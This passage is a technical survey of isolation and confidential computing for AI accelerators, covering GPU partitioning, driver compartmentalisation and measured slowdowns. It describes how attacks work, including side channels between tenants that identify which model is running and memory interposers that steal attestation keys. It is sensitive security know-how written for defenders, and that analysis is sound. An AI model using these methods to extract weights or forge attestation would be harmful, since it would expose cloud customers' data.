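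On an FPGA, sNPU needed only about 1% more on-chip memory and almost no extra logic. That is consistent with adding one bit to each 128-bit line, which is 0.8%. But one bit separates only two groups. If two companies both run secret models, both are marked "secure", and only the Monitor's software keeps them apart. A cloud chip with 16 tenants would need four bits, or about 3% of a 128-bit line. Feng and colleagues also leave out side channels, in which an attacker learns secrets from timing or other indirect signs. Side channels are the main weakness of partitioned GPUs.

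### How commercial GPUs divide one chip

NVIDIA offers two ways to run several customers' programs on a GPU at the same time. One of them, Multi-Process Service (MPS), does not partition the hardware, as NVIDIA acknowledges, so one program can leave too little of it for the others. Programs under MPS also share one CUDA context (the driver's record of a running GPU program), so an invalid memory access by one can crash the rest. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) describes changes to NVIDIA's open driver code that stop nine kinds of such faults from spreading. MPS is a poor choice for programs from unrelated customers, but it suits cooperating programs from one company.

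Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA, each has its own SMs, L2 cache banks (the L2 is the large cache that all SMs normally share), memory controllers and paths between them. One tenant therefore cannot slow another by flooding the cache. The partitions come only in certain sizes and positions. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) gives an example of a GPU that cannot host a large partition even though it has enough adjacent free space for one.

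MIG stops a tenant from addressing another's memory, but researchers keep finding parts of the chip that it leaves shared:

- The last cache for address translations. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) used it on a commercial cloud to send data between partitions at up to 31 kilobits per second.
- The timing of the L2 cache. MIG divides the cache, but Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars* (2026), found that memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait for earlier memory operations, also delay other partitions. An attacker can use the delays to tell when a victim launches GPU kernels.
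- The memory's clock frequency. *Veiled Pathways* describes how one partition can signal to another by making the frequency change.
- The counters that decide when to move data from the host's memory to the GPU's.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), the newest finding, shows how one tenant can detect another's activity on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and when it has read a region 256 times, the driver moves the data into HBM. The GPU has only enough counters for roughly 370 pages, and all partitions share them. A spy reads one of its own pages 254 times, waits, then reads it twice more. The page moves only if its counter is still in place, so if it doesn't move, the spy knows that another tenant's activity has pushed the counter out.

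The spy can also time how long the driver takes to move a page, which is longer when the driver is busy with another tenant. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a program on these timings to recognise 20 AI models. On a different provider's machines, it picked the right model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They also estimated how many tokens (pieces of words) a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. That test used 20 prompts on one small model that handled one request at a time. A busy service processes many requests together, which would make the estimate harder.

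NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The first point is reasonable so far, since nobody has used the leak to read weights or prompt text. The second does not address the attack, which requires the tenants to share counters and a driver but not a link.

The danger also depends on whether the attacker has help inside the victim's partition. The 31 kilobits per second that Zhang and colleagues measured is the speed of a covert channel, in which a program in the victim's partition deliberately sends data out. At that speed, 100 GB of weights would take about 300 days to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second. Without such a program, the attacker is limited to side channels, which have mostly revealed what kind of program a neighbour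 is running and when.

Separate virtual machines do not remove the problem. In the setup described in NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, each virtual machine gets its own MIG partition and runs its own copy of the driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another attack, MIGraine, that works even in this setup. Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated side channels between virtual machines on a shared GPU, using its translation caches. Information can leak even between whole GPUs through the links that connect them, and *NVBleed* (2025) reports such a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

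Designers could give each partition its own migration counters, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose. But MIG divides a chip that otherwise works as a single unit, and each study has found another part that the partitions still share. A buyer should ask the vendor for a list of all shared hardware and software.

### Moving the driver out of the kernel

The driver is the most important software that tenants share. Containers package programs without giving them their own operating system, so tenants in containers all use the host's driver. The driver runs inside the kernel, so an attacker who takes it over controls the host and every tenant. One Linux GPU driver has more than three million lines of code. According to Google's figures for 2023, attackers used nine Android flaws to gain higher privileges before a fix existed, and four of those flaws were in GPU drivers.

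*Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) moved Panfrost, an open driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, out of the kernel on Arm's Morello prototype. The kernel already used CHERI throughout, but capabilities alone don't stop a driver that contains malicious code. A kernel driver legitimately holds a capability that leads to the user ID of the calling program. Two lines of hostile code could set that ID to zero and give the program full administrator rights.

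In the new design, most of the driver runs as an ordinary process, and the kernel keeps three small parts:

- Code that writes the GPU's page tables. It can map only memory that the kernel has already set aside for GPU buffers, so the driver cannot use the GPU to read the rest of the host's memory.
- A general framework that passes requests and interrupts (signals from the GPU that need a quick response) between the kernel and the driver.
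- A restricted interpreter for the first step of handling an interrupt, because waking the driver process would take too long. A capability limits it to the GPU's control registers.

The driver process also needs to write to control registers, so the framework gives it a capability that covers most of them but excludes those that set the location of the page tables.

The researchers built the driver in two versions. One runs as a standard Unix process with its own address space. The other runs as a CHERI compartment, which shares an address space with the programs that use the GPU and relies on capabilities to keep them apart. The compartment is faster because the driver and the programs can pass each other a capability to a message instead of copying the message, and because the CPU does not have to switch page tables or discard its branch predictions.

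| | Unix process | CHERI compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown, computing | 7.9% | 6% |
| Largest slowdown, computing | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Average slowdown, graphics | 5.5% | 5% |
| Largest slowdown, graphics | 12.6% | 11.2% |

The slowdown varies between programs because each GPU kernel that a program submits adds a little time. It is roughly *s* × *t* / *T*, where *s* is the number of submissions, *t* the extra time for each and *T* the original run time. Programs that submit a few long kernels barely slow down. The two worst cases submitted many short ones and waited for each to finish. Language models generate text with many short kernels, so a chatbot service could be closer to these worst cases unless it submits new work while the GPU is still busy, but nobody has measured this.

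Most of the security benefit comes from leaving the kernel, which needs no CHERI hardware. The compartment reduces the average slowdown by less than two percentage points. It also introduces a possible leak, because CPUs guess which instructions come next and start running them early, and on Morello this early execution can cross from one compartment into another. Metzger and colleagues propose a new CPU register to prevent this. No chip has the register yet, so their measurements include an estimate of the delay it would add. Their system also could not revoke capabilities to freed memory, so a process might keep access to a buffer after its owner had released it.

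After the move, a compromised driver could no longer take over the kernel directly, but it would still control the GPU. It could stop jobs, delay them or change the GPU's power settings. It also creates buffers and submits work for every client, so it could presumably read or alter their data, including an AI service's weights and prompts. Protecting a customer's job from the driver requires confidential computing.

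Panfrost has only 3,209 lines of code, and the three parts left in the kernel total 4,511, so the kernel ended up with more code. Adding that code makes sense for a driver with millions of lines, particularly if several drivers share the framework, but the researchers have not tried one that large. They also had no official documentation for the Mali GPU and had to guess which registers were safe. Early NVIDIA GPUs had several indirect routes to the same registers and memory, and missing one would defeat the design. CapChecker, CHERI-SIMT and this study all came out of CAPcelerate, a £1.2 million British project, so they are not independent evidence for using capabilities with accelerators.

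### Where to draw the boundaries

The stronger choice at each boundary is worth its cost only in certain cases.

| Boundary | Sensible default | Stronger choice | When to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and host | IOMMU switched on, with whole pages for each buffer | CapChecker | The host has CHERI, and the accelerator uses a few buffers that the CPU allocates |
| Tasks inside an NPU | Clear the scratchpad between tasks | ID bits on scratchpad lines and network messages | Secret and untrusted models must run at the same time |
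| Tenants on a GPU | MIG, with a separate virtual machine and driver for each tenant | A whole GPU for each tenant | A neighbour could profit from knowing which model is running, or when |
| Driver and kernel | Driver in its own process | CHERI compartment | Programs submit many short kernels, and the CPU can keep its guesses inside a compartment |

Running the driver in a separate process is the hardest default to get today, because Windows, macOS and Linux all keep the low-level GPU driver in the kernel. A chipmaker that writes its own driver can plan for this separation from the start by grouping the dangerous control registers together and documenting them.

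The clearest sign of a badly drawn boundary is that the confined side can write to trusted state. CapChecker's Coarse mode has this flaw because the accelerator can change the address bits that identify the buffer it is using. The GPUBreach attack exploited the same flaw in the buffers the driver shares with the GPU. By contrast, an sNPU core cannot change its own ID bit, and CapChecker's Fine mode identifies a buffer by the port a request arrives on.

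A reviewer can look for this flaw by listing the data each check relies on and asking who can write to it. A driver and a GPU have to share some memory to exchange commands and results, so the trusted side should copy each value into private memory before checking it, as a well-designed boot ROM does with firmware. The trusted side should also refer to its own objects by number, as the Panfrost framework does, and never accept a raw address from the side it is trying to confine.

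## Confidential computing and memory encryption

Moving the driver out of the kernel protects the host, but the driver and the machine's operator can still read a customer's prompts and weights. Confidential computing puts the driver inside the customer's virtual machine and shuts the host out of it. The CPU encrypts the memory of this confidential virtual machine (CVM) with a key that the host never receives. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An accelerator's confidential mode extends this protection to the accelerator itself.

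### How a prompt reaches the GPU

A GPU's confidential mode cannot work without a CVM, as Gu and colleagues explain, because the CVM configures the GPU and holds the prompts and weights before the GPU receives them. Once the GPU has started its verified firmware and agreed on session keys with the driver, a prompt travels as follows:

1. The prompt starts in the CVM's private memory. The CPU's memory controller encrypts each block on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on its way back.
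2. The CPU does not let the GPU read private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the prompt again with a session key and puts the result in a staging buffer, which is in ordinary memory that the host and the GPU can both read.
3. The GPU fetches the encrypted prompt over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
4. The SMs work on the plaintext. The answer returns through a staging buffer in the same way.

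The driver sends commands to the GSP through a separate encrypted channel. The host can still see when transfers happen and roughly how large they are, and it can block them.

### Releasing keys after attestation

A company that runs its model in someone else's data centre can store the weights there encrypted and keep the decryption key on its own server. The server releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. In a typical design, the CVM creates a new key pair and has the CPU include the public key and a random number from the server in its attestation report. The server checks the report and the GPU's evidence against the owner's rules, which might list the permitted software, set minimum firmware versions and require debugging to be off. If everything matches, the server encrypts the decryption key with the CVM's public key.

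The report must include the public key, because otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine report from another CVM and receive the weights' key in that CVM's place.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. On the H100, however, the driver and GPU agree on session keys before the verifier requests any evidence, and the customer's software decides when to make the GPU ready. The attestation requirement is therefore only as strict as that software, and an owner who wants a firm guarantee should enforce it at the key server.

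The server cannot take a key back after releasing it. If the owner later learns of a flaw in the GPU's firmware, the server can refuse the next request, but any CVM that already has the key can keep using it.

### Plaintext in the accelerator's memory

On the H100, encryption stops at the GPU's memory. A firewall controls access to the protected region, but the GPU does not encrypt the data inside it, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which relies on the analysis by Gu and colleagues.

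Asad and Grunseid say in their introduction that the weights also stay encrypted in GPU memory. But they assumed the security and measured only performance, and their list of encrypted paths omits GPU memory, covering only PCIe, the command channel and the links between GPUs. The account that a firewall, rather than encryption, protects this memory is better supported. Speed tests cannot show whether the memory is encrypted, because an encryption engine in the memory controller might slow the GPU very little. On NVIDIA's B300, Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, while a test that streamed data through HBM ran at 91%. They do not explain the 9% loss.

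Access control is a reasonable way to protect HBM because HBM's wires run inside the package. It offers weaker protection on NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000, which also has a confidential mode but uses GDDR7, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board. If the RTX Pro 6000 also leaves its memory unencrypted, that memory would be much easier to probe. The detailed analysis covered only the H100, so buyers should ask NVIDIA whether this card encrypts its memory.

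### From Hopper to Blackwell

Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100, supports confidential computing in two ways. A tenant can use a single GPU with no links to others or, in a mode called Protected PCIe, take the whole group of connected GPUs in a server. The links in that group are private because no other tenant uses them, but a customer who needs only two linked GPUs has to rent the whole group.

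Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink, so a provider can divide a server among several confidential tenants. The B300 server that Yin and Wang tested has eight GPUs and allows partitions of one, two, four or eight. They ran two tenants at the same time with two GPUs each, and each tenant could see only its own pair. Within a pair, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as one program could send data from the CPU. Yin and Wang did not run computations across four or eight GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid ran eight-GPU jobs on a similar B200 server.

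Sharing a server in this way adds a host program, Fabric Manager, that tenants cannot check. It controls which GPUs can reach each other through the switches that connect them. Tenants can verify the CVM, each GPU's identity and mode, and whether the links appear healthy. Yin and Wang found that tenants cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or what routes it has programmed into the switches.

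A hostile operator could therefore send a tenant's traffic along the wrong route. The encryption should keep that traffic unreadable if each GPU agreed on keys with the right partner, but neither study tested this. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can attest to itself and having it sign the routes. Until then, a customer with very valuable weights has some reason to prefer a whole server.

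### Google's TPU 8tx

Google announced TPU 8tx, a confidential-computing version of its own accelerator, on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). In *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), both AMD and Mark Lohmeyer, Google's head of AI infrastructure, describe TPU 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing.

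Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the 8tx as using the same silicon as TPU 8t, Google's training chip from April. The main changes are a lower-latency network and a fifth-generation AMD EPYC host CPU in place of Google's Arm-based Axion. Google has not said why it changed the CPU. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that all of Google's confidential virtual machines run on AMD or Intel processors, so Axion had no ready equivalent.

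Dotson (2026) reports in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that the 8tx has a secure enclave built into its hardware. If that is correct and the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, either the 8t already contained the necessary circuits or much of the protection comes from the host.

According to TechRadar, AMD says that prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in host memory and in transit, with "hardware isolation" while the TPU runs. That wording suggests that the TPU uses internal access control, as NVIDIA's GPUs do. AMD also says that its processor checks each TPU's identity and configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. This resembles TDISP, a standard that lets a CVM give a verified device access to its private memory. Direct access would remove the staging buffers and the extra encryption step.

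| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell | TPU 8tx, according to AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Between CPU and accelerator | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, with direct access to protected memory |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext behind a firewall | Hardware isolation |
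| Between accelerators | Private because one tenant has the whole group | Encrypted NVLink | Encrypted in transit; no details for these links |

Google claims a near-zero performance penalty for the 8tx but has not published benchmarks or given a shipping date. TechRadar reports that key security details are also unpublished. Customers cannot yet evaluate the 8tx as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, which outsiders have examined in some detail.

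### Why text generation slows down

Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai. Both companies are in the confidential computing business and benefit if the slowdown looks small, but both studies also report large ones. Yin and Wang compared the B300 with and without confidential mode on several workloads:

| Workload on one B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
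|---|---|---|---|
| Online serving at a capped request rate, 120-billion-parameter model | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1% |
| Text generation, 27-billion-parameter dense model | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
| Text generation, 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −25% |
| Text generation, 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |
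| Delay before the first token when restoring a saved conversation | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. The capped workload barely slowed because the GPU had spare time to absorb the delays.

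A model generates text one token at a time, and at every step the serving software copies small pieces of data to and from the GPU. Normally it runs several copies at once and prepares the next step while they finish. Confidential mode prevents both. Copies within one CUDA context take turns, so 16 parallel streams of tiny copies finished no faster than a single stream. The program also has to wait for each copy, even one it asked to run in the background. Each copy has a fixed set-up time as well, which is most of the delay for a message of a few bytes.

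Confidential computing also slows large transfers. A single context could send data to the GPU at only 11 GB/s, compared with 55 GB/s in normal mode, though several processes working in parallel reached 34 GB/s. The lower transfer speed makes restoring a saved conversation slow, because the server has to copy more than a gigabyte of the model's intermediate results back to the GPU before it can answer.

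Confidential computing takes a larger share of performance from faster GPUs. With the same software and model, the loss was about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300, because the B300 finishes the arithmetic sooner but spends just as long on the transfers. An overhead measured on Hopper may therefore not carry over to newer chips.

### How much speed software can recover

The simplest fix is to stop the serving software from overlapping its copies. Yin and Wang did this with one setting in vLLM, a widely used serving program. On the 27-billion-parameter model, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, which recovered 57% of the loss from the normal-mode rate of 4,522. The same setting cut the delay for a restored conversation from 935 to 413 milliseconds, almost back to normal.

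Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread. Their abstract says the patch recovered up to 92% of the loss, but their measurements show that it recovered about half. With 512 simultaneous requests, throughput was 5,026 tokens per second before the patch, 5,518 after it, and 6,020 in normal mode, so the patched software reached 92% of normal throughput. Their access to the B300 ended before they could repeat this test, though a similar patch on the older H200 improved throughput by 6–7%.

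Model loading improved the most. vLLM's default method took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode, while a loader that prepared several contexts in advance and used them in parallel took 8.4 seconds. Faster loading helps providers that start extra servers when demand rises.

Asad and Grunseid measured B200 GPUs and came to a more optimistic conclusion:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
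|---|---|
| One GPU, unpatched SGLang (another serving program), 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched SGLang, 72-billion-parameter model | Under 1% at most loads; 6.5% in the worst case |
| Four GPUs, mixture-of-experts model, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training with 16-bit numbers, dense model | 13% longer per step |
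| Eight GPUs, training with 8-bit numbers, same model | 24% longer per step |

The paper's summary figure of 1–3% overhead for well-configured inference is fair for long answers, but the overhead should be higher for a service that reads long documents and returns short answers. The single-GPU comparison also overstates the benefit of the patches, because the patched test used a larger model, which spends more of its time on arithmetic. The paper's headline figure for training overhead, 10–13%, excludes the 8-bit result.

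With several GPUs, most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting NVLink traffic. Encryption cut bandwidth by 11–18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Software patches cannot remove this slowdown, but operators can reduce it by sending less data over the links. For example, Asad and Grunseid's four-GPU setup delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight-GPU setup with half the slowdown.

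The studies disagree about why single-GPU serving slows down in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to start work on the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. Their test model in vLLM issued about 185 such commands per step, adding roughly 2.2 milliseconds, which matches the slowdown they measured. Yin and Wang's model slowed by 8.7 milliseconds per step, but nearly all of that difference disappeared when they compared both modes with overlapping turned off, so slower commands cannot explain most of it. The two teams used different models and very different numbers of simultaneous requests, so each explanation may be right for its own test. Both teams give similar advice, recommending that operators bundle commands together, keep the weights on the GPU, and move any waiting off the main thread.

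Some losses do not appear in these percentages. In confidential mode, GPUs cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so traffic between servers must pass through both servers' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect, which could be large for models that span several servers. NVIDIA also disables detailed GPU profiling so that timing data does not leak secrets, and this makes slow services harder to diagnose.

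### What fast memory encryption leaves out

The DDRop attack showed that Intel's and AMD's processors do not detect all tampering with a confidential virtual machine's memory, although Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware detects any tampering, including the replay of old encrypted data.

The gap exists because the CPU encrypts memory on every access that misses its caches, and it has to do so within nanoseconds. To save time and space, Intel and AMD use encryption that depends on only three things:

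ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The ciphertext is the same size as the data, so it needs no extra storage. But if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical both times. Someone watching the wires can see when a value repeats and, with enough observations, work out some of the values.

To hide repeats, the CPU would have to mix in a counter that changes with every write, and store that counter for each block. To detect altered data (integrity), it would also have to store an authentication code, a short keyed checksum. This code alone does not guarantee that the data is current (freshness), because an attacker can replay an old block with its old code. The CPU would therefore also have to check that each counter value is current. Billions of counters would not fit on the chip, so the CPU would store them in memory and protect them with a tree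 of further codes, whose root stays on the chip.

If each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication code, these would take up a fifth of the memory and, without caching, a fifth of the bandwidth, not counting the tree. On a Rubin GPU, whose HBM runs at 22 TB/s according to Tom's Hardware, that would be 4.4 TB/s. Better designs share counters between blocks and cache them, but the overhead is still substantial. Intel's early SGX, which protected small regions of memory called enclaves, used such a tree for a protected area of only 128 MB. Intel dropped the tree when it extended SGX to the much larger memories of servers. TDX offers an optional 28-bit authentication code, which catches altered data but not replay.

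Encrypting a link is easier than encrypting memory because messages on PCIe or NVLink arrive in order, so each end only has to keep a count of the messages exchanged. A replayed message doesn't match the count and fails the check. The link to the GPU can therefore have stronger protection than the host memory it connects to.

### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that exploit these gaps. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker needs to open the server once to install it and needs control of the host's operating system. A data-centre operator has both kinds of access.

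| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX; an altered AMD virtual machine that still passed attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The attestation key of a server with SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, which can forge reports for SGX and TDX; a program's signing key from an AMD virtual machine |

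WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted traffic and exploit repeated ciphertexts. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses after the server has started, so that the processor reads or writes the wrong block. TEE.fail is the most important for current AI servers because it works on DDR5, the memory they use. It also worked with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding enabled, an option on fifth-generation EPYC processors that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. Google's TPU 8tx uses the same generation of CPU.

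The attestation keys are more valuable than any single customer's data, because anyone with a genuine key can sign a report that falsely identifies an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine as a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The signature is valid, so the customer's key server cannot detect the forgery and releases the weights.

The TEE.fail attack also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, without extracting a key from a GPU. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but does not prove that the GPU is attached to the virtual machine the customer is communicating with. The customer relies on the CVM for that, so an attacker with a forged CPU report can present a real report from a GPU elsewhere and run the job without any protection. Gu and colleagues point out that even with a genuine GPU in the right machine, an attacker who compromises the CVM also defeats the GPU's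 protection, because the CVM can fully configure the GPU.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside their products' threat models, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. The researchers answered that customers buy confidential computing because they do not trust the operator, who can open the server. The companies never promised this protection in their technical documents, and a full fix would require new memory hardware, but the researchers have the better argument about how the products are sold. TechRadar reports that Lohmeyer promoted TPU 8tx as lowering the risk of operators with physical access reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' buildings, a risk that AMD's threat model excludes.

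### Defences against physical access

Keeping memory inside the package stops an interposer because there is no slot to put it in. This works for HBM, but server CPUs need more memory than currently fits in their packages. The B300 server in Yin and Wang's tests had 3,072 GB in 32 removable modules, and an interposer could be fitted at any of them.

AMD announced tamper protection in November 2026. To stop attacks that use a board fitted between the CPU and its memory, such a feature would have to detect the board even if someone installed it while the server was off or before delivery. Buyers should ask for evidence that the feature has been tested for this. Locked racks, cameras and inspections of the memory slots also help, but only if someone other than the suspected operator controls them.

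An accelerator designer could also rely less on the CPU. The owner's key server could check the accelerator directly and encrypt the weights' key so that only the accelerator can decrypt it. If the accelerator also blocked copying of the decrypted weights back to the host, someone tapping the CPU's memory would see only encrypted weights. The user's device would likewise have to encrypt prompts for the accelerator. The accelerator would then have to do some of the work that the CVM does now, such as splitting text into tokens, which would make its firmware larger and harder to check.

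## How much these protections reduce the attack surface

An accelerator's attack surface is the set of interfaces and flaws that an attacker could exploit. Researchers and vendors often report what percentage of it a feature removes. That percentage depends heavily on what they counted, and most published figures are for CPUs.

### Three ways to measure a reduction

The most common way to measure this reduction is to count how many past flaws a feature would have stopped. The count may cover hundreds of real flaws, but only those that somebody found and reported. A flaw that crashes a program usually counts as much as one that gives an attacker full control. The count also does not predict break-ins, because an attacker needs only one working flaw. If a feature stops 60% of the flaws in a driver, attackers can still search among the other 40%.

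Counting blocked attacks works best for checks that always give the same result. A seven-bit memory tag may catch 99.2% of bad accesses, but Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) warns that attackers tend to find ways to leak the secret values such schemes rely on.

Researchers can also let attackers try to break a protected system. This tests all the parts together and can expose mistakes that nobody thought to count. The outcome depends on the attackers' skill, how long they have and what the rules allow. An exercise over the internet, for example, cannot reveal an attack like TEE.fail, which needs hardware fitted at the memory slot.

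A mathematical proof can show that a design has a particular property, for example that no program can widen its own capabilities. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible program. But it covers only that property, and it relies on assumptions, such as memory keeping the values a program writes to it.

None of the studies described here compares how often attackers break into accelerators with and without a feature, which would be the most direct measure of its effect. Nobody could make that comparison yet for CHERI on GPUs, because the only implementation is a research prototype on an FPGA.

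### Where the 70% figure comes from

Papers on memory safety often say that about 70% of serious security flaws are memory-safety bugs. The figure has two main sources, both about CPU software. Microsoft told a conference in 2019 that such bugs caused 70% of the vulnerabilities in its products from 2006 to 2018. The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, reported the same share for its serious security bugs. Both codebases are very large and consist mostly of C and C++.

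The share of vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs varies by codebase. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) cites figures showing that it fell from 76% to 24% in Android over six years, as part of a shift to memory-safe languages. The paper also cites a Google estimate that memory-safety bugs make up about 75% of the flaws used in zero-day attacks (those that begin before a fix exists). The Google estimate is more relevant to defenders because it covers flaws that attackers have used.

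Some papers have turned the 70% figure into a claim about CHERI. *CHERI-Crypt* (Jackson, Jiang and Oswald, 2025), a paper on encrypting the memory behind capabilities, says that capability architectures can "eradicate approximately 70%" of the software attack surface. Its introduction applies the 70% only to common memory vulnerabilities. The Microsoft study cited there roughly supports the introduction's claim, but not the one about the attack surface.

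### Past flaws that CHERI would have stopped

*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. If memory-safety bugs make up 70% of all flaws, two thirds of them is about 47% of the total.

Two years later, Microsoft put the share at about 43% for CHERI with spatial safety and existing mitigations, and almost 70% once CHERI also protects the heap against use-after-free bugs. These are more likely shares of the memory-safety reports alone, although Microsoft's wording implies shares of all vulnerabilities reported in 2019. If memory-safety bugs made up 70% of all reports, CHERI could stop almost 70% of all reported vulnerabilities only by stopping nearly every memory-safety bug, and Microsoft's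 own researchers list several kinds that it misses. The original analysis gave only 31% for CHERI in its default configuration.

Joly and Amar's conference talk *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2021) lists the kinds of bugs that remain exploitable under CHERI. These include use-after-free, type confusion (where a program treats an object as a different kind of object) and reads of uninitialised memory. Joly and Amar add that CHERI makes even these bugs much harder to exploit.

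Operating system kernels are a closer match for accelerators, since the GPU driver is usually part of one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, classified 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, with at least two people examining each. They also compared CHERI with Rust on a set of Linux driver flaws from an earlier study:

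| Flaws examined | Stopped by CHERI with spatial safety only | Stopped by CHERI with temporal safety too | Stopped by Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Microsoft in 2019, with other mitigations | About 43% | Almost 70% | – |
| Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% | – |
| Linux device drivers | 38% | 70% | 84% |

The higher CHERI figures for kernels are still hypothetical because CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD adapted for CHERI, does not revoke capabilities inside its kernel. Li and colleagues are not sure that a practical scheme is possible, because kernels allocate and free memory so often. Linux's network code, for example, allocates memory for every packet. A designer who wants to protect a driver with CHERI today should therefore plan on 38% rather than 70%.

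Many of the kernel flaws that CHERI would miss are non-memory errors, such as missing permission checks, deadlocks, leaked resources and infinite loops. These can be serious, but many only crash or freeze the machine. The percentages may understate CHERI's value because it stops the most severe flaws, which let an attacker read or write memory through bad pointers. However, when CHERI catches an error in kernel code, the kernel will probably crash, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to interrupt a service.

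### The thinner evidence from GPUs

None of these studies has a comparable classification for code that runs on a GPU. The survey of 175 benchmark applications found 13 buffer overflows, so roughly 7% of the programs contained an overflow if no program had more than one. The survey cannot be used to estimate what share of GPU security flaws are memory-safety bugs, because it did not collect the other kinds. Bounds checks would miss some of the bugs that the automated search of CUDA programs found, such as the data races.

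NVIDIA's driver bulletins could supply some of the missing data, but a short list of consequences helps little. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* reports that the flaws in the May 2026 bulletin could allow denial of service, privilege escalation, information disclosure, data tampering and code execution, any of which could result from a memory bug or a missing permission check.

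One flaw in that bulletin was a use-after-free bug with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to a customer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. An attacker needs access to the machine before exploiting it. CHERI would stop such a bug only with temporal safety, which kernels do not yet have. One case cannot show how common these bugs are, so until someone classifies a full year of NVIDIA's bulletins, the Linux driver study is the best available guide, though its sample covers all kinds of drivers.

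No equivalent estimate exists for GPU kernels or for the firmware on engines such as the GPU System Processor (GSP). A vendor that claims a 70% reduction for an accelerator is applying a CPU figure to different software.

### What attackers achieved against protected processors

Between July and October 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA invited outside researchers to attack experimental secure processors. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports the results. Several teams had added their own protections to RISC-V processors, which ran on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. The teams loaded the systems with applications that an attacker could exploit on an ordinary processor.

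More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the exercise and found 10 valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high in severity. They rarely succeeded through the vulnerable applications that DARPA supplied. Most of the reports came from a separate challenge to write any program that contradicted a team's security claims. Most of the critical flaws arose from how the hardware, firmware and operating system worked together.

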